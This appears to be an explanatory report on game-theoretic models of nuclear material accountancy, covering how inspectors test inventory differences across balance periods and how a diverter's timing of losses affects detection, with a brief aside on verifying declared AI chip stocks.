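# Inspection games over the timing of diversion across material balance periods

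## What is a material balance, and why does a diverter's timing matter?

Material accountancy is a method of controlling dangerous or valuable material through bookkeeping and measurement. The holder records everything that enters and leaves a defined area and periodically measures what the area contains, and an inspector compares the records with the measurements. Its most developed use is in nuclear safeguards, the checks by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that states keep civilian uranium and plutonium out of weapons. Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, also mention applications to limits on pollutants and to the control of troops and equipment under arms control agreements.

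An inspection game is a mathematical model of the conflict between an inspector and a party that may break the rules. In the material accountancy version, that party is called the diverter. The diverter decides how much material to remove between one stocktaking and the next, and the inspector chooses a statistical test for the resulting figures.

Timing also matters for AI chips, the processors used to train and run large AI models, when a state declares a stock of them and lets inspectors check it at intervals. The state could remove the chips in a single year or a few at a time over many years, and the inspector would again have to tell a real loss from errors in counting and record-keeping.

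### The balance for one inventory period

An inventory period is the time between two successive physical inventories, the occasions on which the operator of a plant measures all the material on hand. At the end of the period the operator closes the balance:

Z = I₀ + T − I₁

Here I₀ is the opening inventory, T is the net transfers (receipts minus shipments) and I₁ is the closing inventory. The sum I₀ + T is the book inventory, the amount that should be present. Z is the inventory difference, which safeguards inspectors call "material unaccounted for", or MUF. Suppose a plant opens the year with 50 kg of plutonium, receives 240 kg, ships 238 kg and finds 49.5 kg at the end of the year. The book inventory is 52 kg, so the difference is 2.5 kg, an apparent loss. A negative difference would be an apparent gain.

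Matter does not vanish, so with perfect measurements Z would equal the amount removed and would be zero for an honest operator. Real measurements have errors, because the operator weighs containers, analyses small samples, and can sometimes only estimate what remains inside the process equipment. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) therefore distinguishes two kinds of plant. Where the material consists of countable items, such as fuel assemblies, Z should be zero, and any other value indicates a problem such as an accounting mistake. Where workers handle powders and solutions in bulk, a non-zero Z is normal.

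If the three measurements have independent errors, their variances add:

σ² = var(I₀) + var(T) + var(I₁)

The standard deviation σ measures how far the difference typically is from zero when no material has been diverted. The IAEA expects it to be about 0.2% of the material for uranium enrichment, 1% for plutonium reprocessing and 25% for separate stores of waste. These benchmarks come from operating experience in the 1970s, and a particular plant may do better or worse.

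### How much material, and how soon

Whether a given σ is small enough depends on the amount the inspector wants to detect. In the models, this amount is fixed and called the goal quantity, M, which is the total the diverter wants to have removed by the end. In nuclear safeguards, the natural choice for M is the significant quantity, which the IAEA defines as the approximate amount of material for which the manufacture of a nuclear explosive device cannot be ruled out. This is currently 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of uranium-235 in low enriched uranium. These values allow for losses in processing, so they differ from the critical mass of a bomb.

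The IAEA's inspection goal for a plant has a quantity component and a timeliness component. The quantity component requires inspectors to be able to conclude that nobody diverted a significant quantity of material over an inventory period. The timeliness component requires periodic checks that can rule out the abrupt diversion of a significant quantity during a calendar year. How often these checks need to happen depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into weapon components. The IAEA estimates that this would take 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks for their pure compounds, one to three months for the same materials in irradiated fuel, and three to twelve months for low enriched uranium.

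The IAEA and game theorists define abrupt and protracted diversion differently. For the IAEA, a diversion is abrupt if a significant quantity is removed in a single action, and protracted if it is removed in small amounts within one inventory period. In the game theorists' models, a diversion is abrupt if the diverter takes the whole goal quantity in one inventory period, in any number of removals, and protracted if the diverter spreads it over several periods. From here on, this report uses the models' definitions, because an inspector who sees only the balances cannot tell how removals were timed within a period.

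### Testing a single difference

The inspector has to decide between two hypotheses. Under the first, nobody removed any material and Z has expected value zero. Under the second, an amount M is missing and Z has expected value M. In the standard model, Z follows a normal distribution with the same known standard deviation σ in both cases. The inspector raises an alarm when Z exceeds a threshold s.

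The false alarm probability α fixes this threshold. Write Φ(x) for the chance that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x, and U for the inverse of Φ, which turns a probability back into a value of x. Thus Φ(1.645) = 0.95 and U(0.95) = 1.645. An honest difference exceeds s with probability 1 − Φ(s/σ), and setting this equal to α gives

s = σ · U(1 − α)

When M is missing, the distribution of Z keeps its shape and moves up by M. The chance that Z lands above the threshold is then Φ((M − s)/σ), and after inserting s one obtains the detection probability:

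1 − β = Φ(M/σ − U(1 − α))

Only the ratio M/σ and the false alarm probability enter. As an illustration, take a reprocessing plant that handles 240 kg of plutonium in a year and apply the 1% benchmark to that throughput, so that σ = 2.4 kg. With α = 5% the threshold is 2.4 × 1.645, or about 3.9 kg, and the loss of one significant quantity sets off the alarm with probability Φ(8/2.4 − 1.645) = Φ(1.69), about 95%. A plant with a larger throughput but the same relative accuracy does far worse:

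| Plutonium handled in the period | σ | Detection of 8 kg, α = 5% | Detection of 8 kg, α = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 kg | 2.4 kg | 95% | 84% |
| 800 kg | 8 kg | 26% | 9% |

The IAEA generally uses small values of α, such as 1%. At the larger plant, a value of 1% gives the inspector roughly a one in eleven chance of detecting the loss of enough plutonium for a weapon.

Taking inventories more often shrinks the transfer error in each balance, because less material passes through the plant in each period. But it also lets the diverter spread the loss over more periods.

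### Several periods and the covariance matrix

Let the inspector watch the plant over a reference period, typically a year, made up of n inventory periods. Each period has its own difference:

Zᵢ = Iᵢ₋₁ + Tᵢ − Iᵢ, for i = 1, ..., n

The closing inventory of one period is the opening inventory of the next, so any error in measuring it enters two balances with opposite signs. If the operator's measurement of I₁ is 1 kg too low, the first balance shows 1 kg too much missing and the second 1 kg too little. Neighbouring differences are therefore negatively correlated, even when the measurements are independent.

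The covariance matrix Σ records these links. Assume that every inventory has the same error variance σ_I² and every period's net transfer the same error variance σ_T², a case that Avenhaus (1982), in *Analysis of Decision Procedures for a Sequence of Inventory Periods*, describes as stable plant conditions. Each difference then has variance 2σ_I² + σ_T², neighbours have covariance −σ_I², and differences further apart have covariance zero because they share no measurement. With v = 2σ_I² + σ_T² and c = σ_I², the matrix for four periods is:

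| Σ | Z₁ | Z₂ | Z₃ | Z₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z₁ | v | −c | 0 | 0 |
| Z₂ | −c | v | −c | 0 |
| Z₃ | 0 | −c | v | −c |
| Z₄ | 0 | 0 | −c | v |

The correlation between neighbouring differences is −c/v, which approaches −1/2 when inventory errors dominate and zero when transfer errors do. Adding all the entries of Σ gives the variance of the summed differences, 2σ_I² + nσ_T². The intermediate inventories cancel because each is added once and subtracted once.

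For example, if σ_I = σ_T = 1 kg, each of the four differences has variance 3 kg², and neighbouring differences have correlation −1/3. Their sum has variance 6 kg², compared with 12 kg² if the differences were independent.

This matrix rests on the somewhat generous assumption that errors in different measurements are unrelated. The IAEA distinguishes random errors, which average out over repeated measurements, from systematic errors, which stay constant over a series of measurements. If a faulty calibration shifts every period's transfers by the same unknown amount, the variance of that shift is added to every entry of Σ. If that variance is larger than σ_I², neighbouring differences become positively correlated.

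### Why "loss" becomes an opponent's choice

A diverter can take 8 kg in only one way over a single period, but in infinitely many ways over four. The diverter chooses a loss pattern M₁, ..., Mₙ, a list of non-negative amounts that add up to M, and the expected value of each Zᵢ becomes Mᵢ. The pattern (8, 0, 0, 0) is abrupt and (2, 2, 2, 2) is protracted, but both reach the goal quantity.

Timing matters because a test may easily detect one pattern of diversion and miss another. In the four-period example, each difference has a standard deviation of 1.73 kg. A test of a single balance with a 5% false alarm probability will almost certainly detect 8 kg missing from that period, but it has only a 31% chance of detecting 2 kg. However, a diverter who takes 2 kg each time has to pass four such tests, and the inspector has four chances of raising a false alarm, so these probabilities alone don't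 show which pattern is safer.

When the pattern of losses is fully specified, the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933) identifies the test with the highest probability of detecting it for a given α. Avenhaus shows that, for normally distributed differences, this test compares a weighted sum of the Zᵢ with a threshold. The weights are the entries of Σ⁻¹M, where M is the full list of losses, so the best weights depend on the pattern.

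With two periods and the same variances as before (3 for each difference, with a covariance of −1), the best test for a loss of 8 kg in the first period uses 3Z₁ + Z₂. The second difference helps even though it contains no loss, because the error of the shared inventory enters it with the opposite sign and so cancels part of the noise in the first. If the same loss occurs in the second period, the best test uses Z₁ + 3Z₂. The inspector must choose the weights without knowing the pattern of losses, but the diverter can choose the pattern with the inspector's likely weights in mind. Ordinary hypothesis testing does not cover this situation, because it assumes that the alternative does not depend on the choice of test.

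### The basic terms of game theory

A game consists of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan of action. Here the inspector's strategies are tests with a given α, and the diverter's are loss patterns. In a zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss, so one number per combination is enough. Restricting both sides to two strategies in the two-period example, with α = 5%, gives the following detection probabilities:

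| Inspector's test | Diverter takes 8 kg in period 1 | Diverter takes 8 kg in period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3Z₁ + Z₂ | 99.9% | 49.5% |
| Z₁ + 3Z₂ | 49.5% | 99.9% |

The inspector chooses a row and wants the number in the chosen cell to be high, and the diverter chooses a column and wants it to be low. A saddle point is a cell whose number is the highest in its column and the lowest in its row, so neither player would do better by switching alone. This table has no saddle point, so in every cell at least one player would do better by switching.

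The solution is a mixed strategy, a random choice among plans with fixed probabilities. If the inspector tosses a coin to choose between the two tests, the detection probability is 74.7% whichever period the diverter chooses. If the diverter tosses a coin to choose the period, the probability is also 74.7% whichever test the inspector runs. These two strategies form a saddle point in mixed strategies, and 74.7% is the value of this small game. The full game has many more tests and loss patterns, including protracted ones, so its value may differ.

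Equilibrium is the more general term, since it applies whether or not the game is zero-sum. It means a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing only their own. The wider conflict between inspector and diverter is not zero-sum, because a false alarm harms both the honest operator and the inspector who raised it. Avenhaus proves that one can still solve it in two steps. The first step holds the false alarm probability α fixed and solves a zero-sum game in which the inspector chooses a test, the diverter chooses a loss pattern, and the payoff is the detection probability. The second step uses the result to find α and the probability that the operator diverts at all.

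### Where the models came from

*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to the analysis of arms control and disarmament in the 1960s. Game-theoretic studies of nuclear safeguards began in 1968, and the nuclear research centre at Karlsruhe in West Germany became a main centre for them. In 1974 Avenhaus and H. Frick published a treatment of material accountancy at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria. Critics objected that such models need numerical values for what detection or a false alarm is worth to a state, and that nobody will ever have them. In 1979 an American peer review group gave a favourable overall judgement but had reservations about immediate practical use. The Karlsruhe group answered the critics with the two-step solution, in which the choice of test and loss pattern no longer depends on those values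 once α is fixed. During the 1970s most of this work sought the highest chance of detection over the whole reference period, and early detection became a main concern only towards 1980. By 1994 Avenhaus and Zamir were analysing a game in which the inspector can raise an alarm after any period and the diverter can stop after seeing a suspiciously large difference.

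## If the verdict comes only at the end, how should a diverter spread the loss?

In the simplest version of the game, which Avenhaus calls the static approach, it matters whether the inspector finds a loss but not when. The diverter chooses a loss pattern before the reference period begins, the inspector chooses a test, and neither can change the plan later. The inspector gives a single verdict after all n inventory differences are in. Avenhaus argues that this wait is realistic because a plant would not stop work as soon as one difference looked suspicious. Avenhaus and Zamir add that a diverter gains nothing by taking less than the goal quantity M and nothing extra by taking more, so a diverter who acts at all takes exactly M. The false alarm probability α stays fixed, as in the first step of the two-step solution.

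This game has a saddle point in which neither player needs to randomize. The inspector runs the sum test, which adds up all the differences and compares the total with one threshold. The diverter spreads the loss over the periods in proportions that depend only on the measurement errors. In the two-period example with a total loss of 8 kg, the sum test has a 99.1% chance of detecting the loss however the diverter splits it. An inspector who could only choose between 3Z₁ + Z₂ and Z₁ + 3Z₂ could guarantee no more than a 74.7% chance.

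### The best test for a known loss pattern

Suppose for now that the inspector knows the loss pattern. Let **M** be the column of losses M₁, ..., Mₙ, whose total is M. Let **Z** be the column of inventory differences and e a column of n ones. A prime turns a column into a row, so e′**Z** is the sum of the differences and e′**M** = M.

A test sorts all possible records **Z** into those that raise an alarm and those that do not. Each record has probability density f₀ if the operator is honest and f₁ if the diverter follows the pattern. Adding a record to the alarm list raises the false alarm probability in proportion to f₀ and the detection probability in proportion to f₁. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the inspector therefore maximizes the detection probability by adding records in descending order of f₁/f₀ until the false alarm probability reaches its limit α.

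For normally distributed differences, f₀ is proportional to exp(−½ **Z**′Σ⁻¹**Z**), and f₁ has the same form with **Z** − **M** in place of **Z**. When one divides the two, the terms that are quadratic in **Z** cancel:

f₁/f₀ = exp(**M**′Σ⁻¹**Z** − ½ **M**′Σ⁻¹**M**)

The second term in the bracket is the same for every record. Ranking records by the ratio is therefore the same as ranking them by **M**′Σ⁻¹**Z**, a weighted sum of the differences. With an honest operator this sum has mean 0 and variance **M**′Σ⁻¹**M**. The diversion raises the mean to **M**′Σ⁻¹**M** and leaves the variance alone. The reasoning for a single balance then gives the detection probability:

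1 − β = Φ(√(**M**′Σ⁻¹**M**) − U(1 − α))

The square root replaces M/σ. It is the number of standard deviations by which the diversion shifts the test statistic.

### The pattern that is hardest to detect

Now let the diverter choose the pattern, on the assumption that the inspector will always have the best test for it. The diverter wants **M**′Σ⁻¹**M** to be as small as possible while the losses still add up to M. The standard method is to attach a Lagrange multiplier λ to the condition on the total and to minimise

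**M**′Σ⁻¹**M** − 2λ(e′**M** − M)

Setting the derivative to zero gives Σ⁻¹**M** = λe, and multiplying by Σ gives **M** = λΣe. The entries must add up to M, which fixes λ at M/(e′Σe). The solution is the pattern M*:

M* = M · Σe / (e′Σe)

The best test against M* follows at once. Its weights are Σ⁻¹M*, and by the condition just derived these are all equal to λ. A test that gives every period the same weight is the sum test. The number e′Σe is the variance of the sum, and inserting M* into the detection formula gives

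1 − β = Φ(M/√(e′Σe) − U(1 − α))

In an example with four periods, let every inventory and every transfer again have an error variance of 1 kg², so that Σ has 3 on the diagonal and −1 next to it. The goal quantity is now 6 kg and α is 5%. The entries of Σe are the row sums of Σ, which are 2, 1, 1 and 2, and they add up to e′Σe = 6. The diverter therefore takes 2 kg in the first period, 1 kg in each middle period and 2 kg in the last. The inspector raises an alarm if the four differences add up to more than 1.645 × √6, or about 4.0 kg. The chance of detection is Φ(6/√6 − 1.645) = Φ(0.80), about 79%.

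The diverter takes more in the first and last periods because they contribute more to the variance of the sum. The i-th entry of Σe is the covariance between Zᵢ and the sum, which is period i's contribution to that variance. An error in the opening inventory I₀ enters only the first difference and an error in the final inventory I₄ enters only the last, so both remain in the sum, while errors in the inventories between them cancel. Each end period therefore contributes σ_I² + σ_T², and each middle period contributes only σ_T².

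Changing the errors changes the pattern:

| Measurement errors | M* for 6 kg | Detection, α = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| All variances 1 kg² | (2, 1, 1, 2) | 79% |
| Inventory variance raised to 4 kg² | (2.5, 0.5, 0.5, 2.5) | 53% |
| All variances 1 kg², plus a calibration error with variance 1 kg² that shifts every period's transfers equally | (1.6, 1.4, 1.4, 1.6) | 36% |

Poor stocktaking shifts the loss towards the ends of the reference period, while a persistent calibration error makes the spread more even. Neither M nor α affects the proportions. A diverter who wants 12 kg instead of 6 kg doubles the loss in every period, and the inspector can run the sum test without knowing how much the diverter wants.

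### Why neither player can do better

The derivation favored the inspector by assuming the best test for whatever pattern the diverter picked. A real inspector has to choose the test without knowing the pattern, but the saddle point means that the inspector does no worse as a result.

Let D(test, pattern) be the probability that a test detects a pattern. Under any pattern with total M, the sum of the differences has mean M and variance e′Σe. The amounts in the individual periods affect neither number, so

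D(sum test, **M**) = D(sum test, M*) for every pattern **M**

and the diverter gains nothing by leaving M*. Against M*, the sum test is the Neyman–Pearson test. Hence

D(any test, M*) ≤ D(sum test, M*) for every test with the same α

and the inspector gains nothing by leaving the sum test. These two statements make the pair a saddle point. They also rule out any gain from randomising. A random mixture of tests is itself a test, which the lemma already covers, and a random mixture of patterns meets the sum test at the same 79% each time.

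Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg (1985), in *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material*, call the value of this game the guaranteed detection probability. The inspector's optimal test achieves at least this probability whatever the diverter does, and no other test with the same α guarantees more.

Frick (1979), in *Optimal Linear Combinations of Accounting Data for the Detection of Nonconstant Losses*, looked for a weighted sum of the accounting data that would be more sensitive than the ordinary overall balance and found none. The proof starts from the detection probability, which for a column of weights a depends on a′**M**/√(a′Σa). Against M* this ratio equals M · a′Σe / (e′Σe · √(a′Σa)). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (a′Σe)² ≤ (a′Σa)(e′Σe), it is at most M/√(e′Σe), the ratio for equal weights. This proof does not cover tests that don't rely on a weighted sum, but the Neyman–Pearson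 argument shows that they cannot do better either. Avenhaus attributes that argument to an unpublished manuscript by Zerrweck and to Avenhaus and Jaech, in *On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space*, both from 1981.

### Every pattern is equally risky against the sum test

All patterns, including M*, give a diverter the same odds against the sum test, and the proof depends on this. Avenhaus writes that the detection probability rises if the operator departs from M*, but this is true only if the inspector then switches to a test that fits the new pattern.

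The table shows what M* does achieve in the running example. It gives detection probabilities for six ways of taking 6 kg, with α = 5%. The second test is the best against the loss of all 6 kg in the first period.

| Inspector's test | (2, 1, 1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) | (3, 0, 0, 3) | (6, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 6, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum test | 79% | 79% | 79% | 79% | 79% | 79% |
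| 21Z₁ + 8Z₂ + 3Z₃ + Z₄ | 49% | 43% | 62% | 98% | 41% | 7% |
| Best test for the pattern in that column | 79% | 81% | 85% | 98% | 99% | 98% |

In the top row, the diverter has no reason to prefer one column to another. The columns differ in the bottom row, which gives the highest detection probability an inspector could reach by guessing the pattern correctly. M* is the only pattern for which a correct guess leaves the inspector with no better test than the sum test.

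M* caps the diverter's chance of detection at 79% whatever test the inspector runs, even one chosen after a tip-off about the plan. A diverter who is certain that the inspector will use the sum test does not need this protection and can take the material whenever it is convenient. The model therefore cannot predict when losses will occur if an inspectorate has publicly committed itself to the sum test, because the diverter does equally well with any pattern of losses.

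The exact proportions also matter less than the formula suggests. An even split raises the cap only from 79% to 81%, and taking half at each end raises it to 85%. The large penalty falls on an abrupt diversion in a period that the inspector has guessed. But the inspector pays heavily for a wrong guess. The test that detects a first-period loss with a probability of 98% detects the same loss in the last period with a probability of 7%, barely above its false alarm rate.

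### Why the interim inventories drop out

Because the interim inventories cancel, the sum of the differences is a single balance for the whole reference period:

Z₁ + ... + Zₙ = I₀ + T₁ + ... + Tₙ − Iₙ

In the running example, the inspector would reach the same 79% if the operator took stock only at the beginning and end and never measured I₁, I₂ or I₃.

The best test discards the interim inventories because the diverter can choose the one pattern of diversion that makes them worthless. Additional data cannot make a well-informed inspector worse off, and the interim inventories are valuable against most patterns. For example, if the diverter takes all 6 kg in the first period, using the interim inventories raises the best achievable detection probability from 79% to 98%.

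When measurement error alone makes an honest plant's four differences add up to 6 kg, the average breakdown by period is (2, 1, 1, 2), because the errors in the sum arise in those proportions. If a diverter removed 6 kg according to M*, the records that add up to 6 kg have the same average breakdown and the same scatter around it. This holds for any other total as well, so once the inspector knows the total, the figures for the single periods contain no further evidence on whether the loss is real. If the diverter instead removed 6 kg evenly, records that add up to 6 kg would average 1.5 kg in each period, and the inspector could use the difference from the honest breakdown as evidence.

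Rearranging the data does not help either. Statisticians often replace correlated differences with independent combinations, which are easier to handle, but Avenhaus shows that any invertible linear transformation leaves the saddle point and its value unchanged. He also reports a 1980 calculation by J. Shipley, who started from the individual inventories and transfers instead of the differences. For two periods with independent measurements, Shipley found numerically that the inspector does better to ignore the middle inventory, and he supposed that the same holds for longer sequences. This is weaker support than the theorem because Shipley's likelihood ratio test estimates the unknown losses from the data, and such a test is not the best one in general.

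The interim inventories show when a loss occurred and make an earlier alarm possible, but the static game doesn't account for either benefit. Avenhaus and colleagues describe the resulting conflict between testing as late as possible to achieve a high detection probability and using intermediate balances to shorten detection time.

### When M* has a negative entry

The derivation fixed the total loss but did not require each entry to be zero or more. A negative entry would mean the diverter secretly adds material in that period and takes that much more in the others. Diverters may have no spare material to add, and Avenhaus and Zamir allow only patterns without negative amounts. The saddle point therefore holds as stated only if no entry of M* is negative.

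An entry is negative when that period's difference has a negative covariance with the sum. This cannot happen if all measurement errors are independent. The covariance is then the variance of that period's transfers, plus the variance of the opening inventory in the first period or of the final inventory in the last, and variances are never negative. A negative entry requires measurement errors that are themselves negatively correlated across periods, for example because a correction to an instrument in one period overcompensates for its error in the period before.

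For two periods, let σ₁ and σ₂ be the standard deviations of the two differences and ρ their correlation. The first entry of M* is negative when ρ < −σ₁/σ₂. In that case Avenhaus and Zamir find an equilibrium in which the diverter takes everything in the second period. If ρ < −σ₂/σ₁, the diverter takes everything in the first. They explain that in each case one difference is so much more precise than the other that the diverter avoids that period altogether.

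Suppose σ₁ = 1 kg, σ₂ = 2 kg, ρ = −0.75 and the goal quantity is 4 kg. The formula gives M* = (−1, 5), which a diverter without spare material cannot carry out. The nearest feasible choice is (0, 4), and the best test against it uses 1.5Z₁ + Z₂. This test puts more weight on the first period, so moving some of the loss there would make detection more likely, and the diversion plan and the test form a saddle point. At α = 5%, the detection probability is 92%, compared with 88% for the sum test, so the sum test is no longer the inspector's best choice. Anyone who applies the formula should first check that every row sum of Σ is zero or more.

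### Tests that assume an even loss

Some analyses of sequences of balances did not consider an opponent. The Rosenbaum report had drawn attention to small losses that accumulate over time and that the inventory difference of a single period cannot reveal. Jaech responded with *On Forming Linear Combinations of Accounting Data to Detect Constant Small Losses*, a late-1970s paper on how to combine data from several periods. He worked at the Exxon Nuclear Company at the time.

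Jaech assumed that the plant loses the same amount, M/n, in every period. He then looked for the weighted sum of the differences that estimates the total loss without bias and with the smallest variance. To be unbiased under an even loss, the weights must add up to n. Minimising a′Σa under this condition gives

a = n · Σ⁻¹e / (e′Σ⁻¹e)

These weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹e, so the test based on them is also the Neyman–Pearson test against an even loss. In the running example they are in the ratio 3 : 4 : 4 : 3, and the estimate of the total loss has a standard deviation of 2.39 kg, compared with 2.45 kg for the plain sum. The improvement comes from the interim inventories. If material disappears at a steady rate, the accumulated loss follows a straight line, and every additional stocktaking helps to estimate its slope. Stewart's *Minimum Variance Linear Unbiased Estimators of Loss and Inventory*,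 published in the same journal issue as Jaech's paper, shows how to estimate a constant loss with ordinary least squares programs.

Jaech's test detects an even loss of 6 kg with a probability of 81%, two percentage points more than the sum test. But it weights the periods unequally, and a diverter who knows the weights will take the material in the first and last periods, where each missing kilogram counts for less. The detection probability then falls to 69%, whether the loss occurs entirely in one of those periods or is split between them. Even against M*, it is only 77%. With the larger inventory variance of 4 kg², Jaech's test detects an even loss with a probability of 58%, compared with 53% for the sum test, but only 45% if the diverter uses the end periods. With two periods of equal variance, the diverter cannot exploit unequal weights, because M* is then an even split and Jaech's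 test coincides with the sum test.

Stewart and his colleague M. A. Wincek made the objection in an unpublished 1980 report, which Avenhaus cites with approval. They pointed out that a test of this kind serves to find constant losses and is of doubtful value against purposeful diversion. Avenhaus applies the same criticism to the requirement that the estimate be unbiased. An operator wants to know how much material the plant is losing and has good reason to ask for an unbiased figure. An inspector mainly needs to know whether anyone is diverting material, and an estimate that is correct on average for one assumed pattern does not help with that. In the running example, a diverter who takes 6 kg in the first period would produce an average estimate of 5.1 kg.

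The criticism extends to any test built for one particular pattern. Seifert (1990), in *Application of Near Real Time Accountancy to Nuclear Material Balance Data*, concludes that such tests are not applicable in practice, because the inspector does not know the pattern. He describes an alternative called GEMUF, which uses the observed differences as estimates of the unknown losses, so that the Neyman–Pearson statistic **M**′Σ⁻¹**Z** becomes **Z**′Σ⁻¹**Z**. GEMUF was designed for use after every period, but an inspector can also apply its statistic once, at the end. In the running example, it would then detect 6 kg taken in the first period with a probability of about 86%, without the inspector guessing the period. Against M* the probability would be only about 47%, because unusual records of every kind, including apparent gains, raise the statistic, and so much of the test's false alarm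 probability comes from records that do not point to a loss.

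## What happens if every period is tested as it closes?

The sum test cannot show when material went missing, so an inspector who also wants to know that has to test each balance separately. These tests are not independent, because neighbouring differences share an inventory. Each test also adds its own chance of a false alarm, so the inspector has to divide the overall α among the periods.

Avenhaus and Frick (1974) dealt with both difficulties in *Game Theoretical Treatment of Material Accountability Problems*, some years before the proof that the sum test is best. In their game the diverter still fixes the loss pattern in advance, and the payoff is the chance of at least one alarm during the reference period. That chance is the same whether the inspector acts on an alarm at once or waits until the end of the year.

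### Making the differences independent

At the start of each new period, the inspector has two figures for the material in the plant: the previous period's closing book inventory and its closing physical inventory. Ordinary accounting carries forward only the physical inventory. Stewart proposed carrying forward a weighted average of the two, with the weights chosen to minimize its variance.

Let Sᵢ₋₁ be the estimated opening inventory of period i, so that the book inventory at its end is Bᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ + Tᵢ. The next opening inventory is then

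Sᵢ = wᵢBᵢ + (1 − wᵢ)Iᵢ, with wᵢ = var(Iᵢ) / (var(Bᵢ) + var(Iᵢ))

The book figure receives more weight when the stocktaking is less accurate. The inspector tests the adjusted difference Xᵢ = Bᵢ − Iᵢ, which equals the ordinary difference Zᵢ plus a fraction wᵢ₋₁ of the previous adjusted difference.

These adjusted differences are uncorrelated. An error in Bᵢ enters Xᵢ with a plus sign and Sᵢ with weight wᵢ, while an error in Iᵢ enters Xᵢ with a minus sign and Sᵢ with weight 1 − wᵢ. The covariance of Xᵢ and Sᵢ is wᵢvar(Bᵢ) − (1 − wᵢ)var(Iᵢ), which is zero because Stewart's weight makes the two terms equal. Later balances depend on the past only through Sᵢ, so they are uncorrelated with Xᵢ too. Since the errors are normally distributed, the adjusted differences are also independent.

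The adjustment has a side effect. If the diverter takes material in period 1, the book inventory is too high, and part of the excess passes into the opening inventory of period 2. The expected value yᵢ of the adjusted difference is thus

yᵢ = Mᵢ + wᵢ₋₁yᵢ₋₁

In the running example, with four periods and all error variances equal to 1 kg², the weights are 1/3, 3/8 and 8/21. A loss of 6 kg in the first period raises the four adjusted differences by 6, 2, 0.75 and 0.29 kg on average, so it still affects the later balances, but less each time.

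This recipe assumes that errors in different measurements are unrelated. When they are not, statisticians construct the independent series from the full covariance matrix, Σ, and scale each term to a standard deviation of 1. Burr and Hamada (2014) use such a series, called SITMUF (standardized, independently transformed MUF). To compute it, the inspector needs an estimate of Σ.

### Dividing the false alarms among the periods

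Let αᵢ be the false alarm probability of the i-th test. With independent tests, an honest operator gets through the whole reference period without an alarm with probability (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)···(1 − αₙ), and the inspector must keep this product equal to 1 − α. Write uᵢ = U(1 − αᵢ) for the threshold in standard deviations and σᵢ for the standard deviation of Xᵢ. The detection probability is then

1 − β = 1 − Φ(u₁ − y₁/σ₁) · Φ(u₂ − y₂/σ₂) ··· Φ(uₙ − yₙ/σₙ)

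Avenhaus and Frick prove that this game has exactly one saddle point. Two conditions determine it. Let h(x) be the normal density at x divided by Φ(x), which measures by what proportion Φ grows when x increases slightly. At the diverter's optimum, moving a gram from one period to another must not change the chance of escape, which requires

h(uᵢ − yᵢ/σᵢ) = λ(1 − wᵢ)σᵢ

with the same λ for every period and wₙ = 0. At the inspector's optimum, moving a little of the false alarm allowance between periods must not change it either, so that

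h(uᵢ − yᵢ/σᵢ) = μh(uᵢ)

with the same μ for every period. The left-hand sides are identical. Equating the right-hand sides removes the losses altogether and leaves h(uᵢ) proportional to (1 − wᵢ)σᵢ. The best αᵢ therefore depend on the measurement errors and on α, but not on the goal quantity M. Avenhaus and Frick regard this property, which the sum test shares, as important for applications.

The solution for the running example, with M = 6 kg and α = 5%, is:

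| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of Xᵢ | 1.73 kg | 1.63 kg | 1.62 kg | 1.62 kg |
| Best αᵢ | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| Alarm threshold | 3.9 kg | 3.8 kg | 3.7 kg | 3.4 kg |
| Diverter's best loss | 2.1 kg | 1.2 kg | 1.2 kg | 1.5 kg |

The inspector assigns the largest share of the allowed false alarms to the last period, because a diversion in that period shows up in only one balance, while earlier diversions also leave a trace in later balances. Avenhaus finds that, for two periods under stable plant conditions, the second test always gets the larger share.

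The pattern is easier to see when the stocktaking is exact, so that all wᵢ are zero. The inspector then carries the physical inventory forward unchanged, and only the transfer errors remain. Suppose there are two periods with σ₁ = 1 kg and σ₂ = 2 kg, a goal quantity of 5 kg and α = 5%. The diverter takes 1.4 kg in the precise period and 3.6 kg in the other, and the inspector sets α₁ at 1.6% and α₂ at 3.5%. Avenhaus interprets this to mean that the operator will divert little, if anything, where measurement is good, and that the inspector will check those periods rather loosely. "Loosely" refers to the smaller false alarm allowance. The threshold for the precise period is lower in kilograms, 2.2 against 3.6, but higher in standard deviations.

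The best thresholds are independent of M only when the diverter can spread the loss freely. Avenhaus also considers a diverter who takes the whole amount in one of two periods, chosen at random. The best thresholds then depend on M, and Avenhaus finds no simple relation between the probability of choosing each period and the amount a protracted diverter would take in it.

Negative amounts can be a problem here too, because the 1974 solution allows the diverter to put material back in some periods. Avenhaus and Frick give a condition that rules this out, but under stable plant conditions it holds only for two periods and fails for more. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so when it fails, one has to check the computed losses for negative values. In the running example they are all positive.

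### The price of separate tests

Against these thresholds the diverter's best pattern has a 50% chance of triggering an alarm, compared with 79% for the sum test.

The comparison looks different for other patterns:

| Loss pattern (kg) | Period-by-period test | Sum test |
|---|---|---|
| (2.1, 1.2, 1.2, 1.5) | 50% | 79% |
| M* = (2, 1, 1, 2) | 52% | 79% |
| (3, 0, 0, 3) | 63% | 79% |
| (6, 0, 0, 0) | 91% | 79% |
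| (0, 0, 0, 6) | 95% | 79% |

Separate tests work better against an abrupt diversion, whichever period the diverter chooses, and they show roughly when it happened. They work badly when the diverter spreads the loss over several periods, as a diverter who knows about the test will do.

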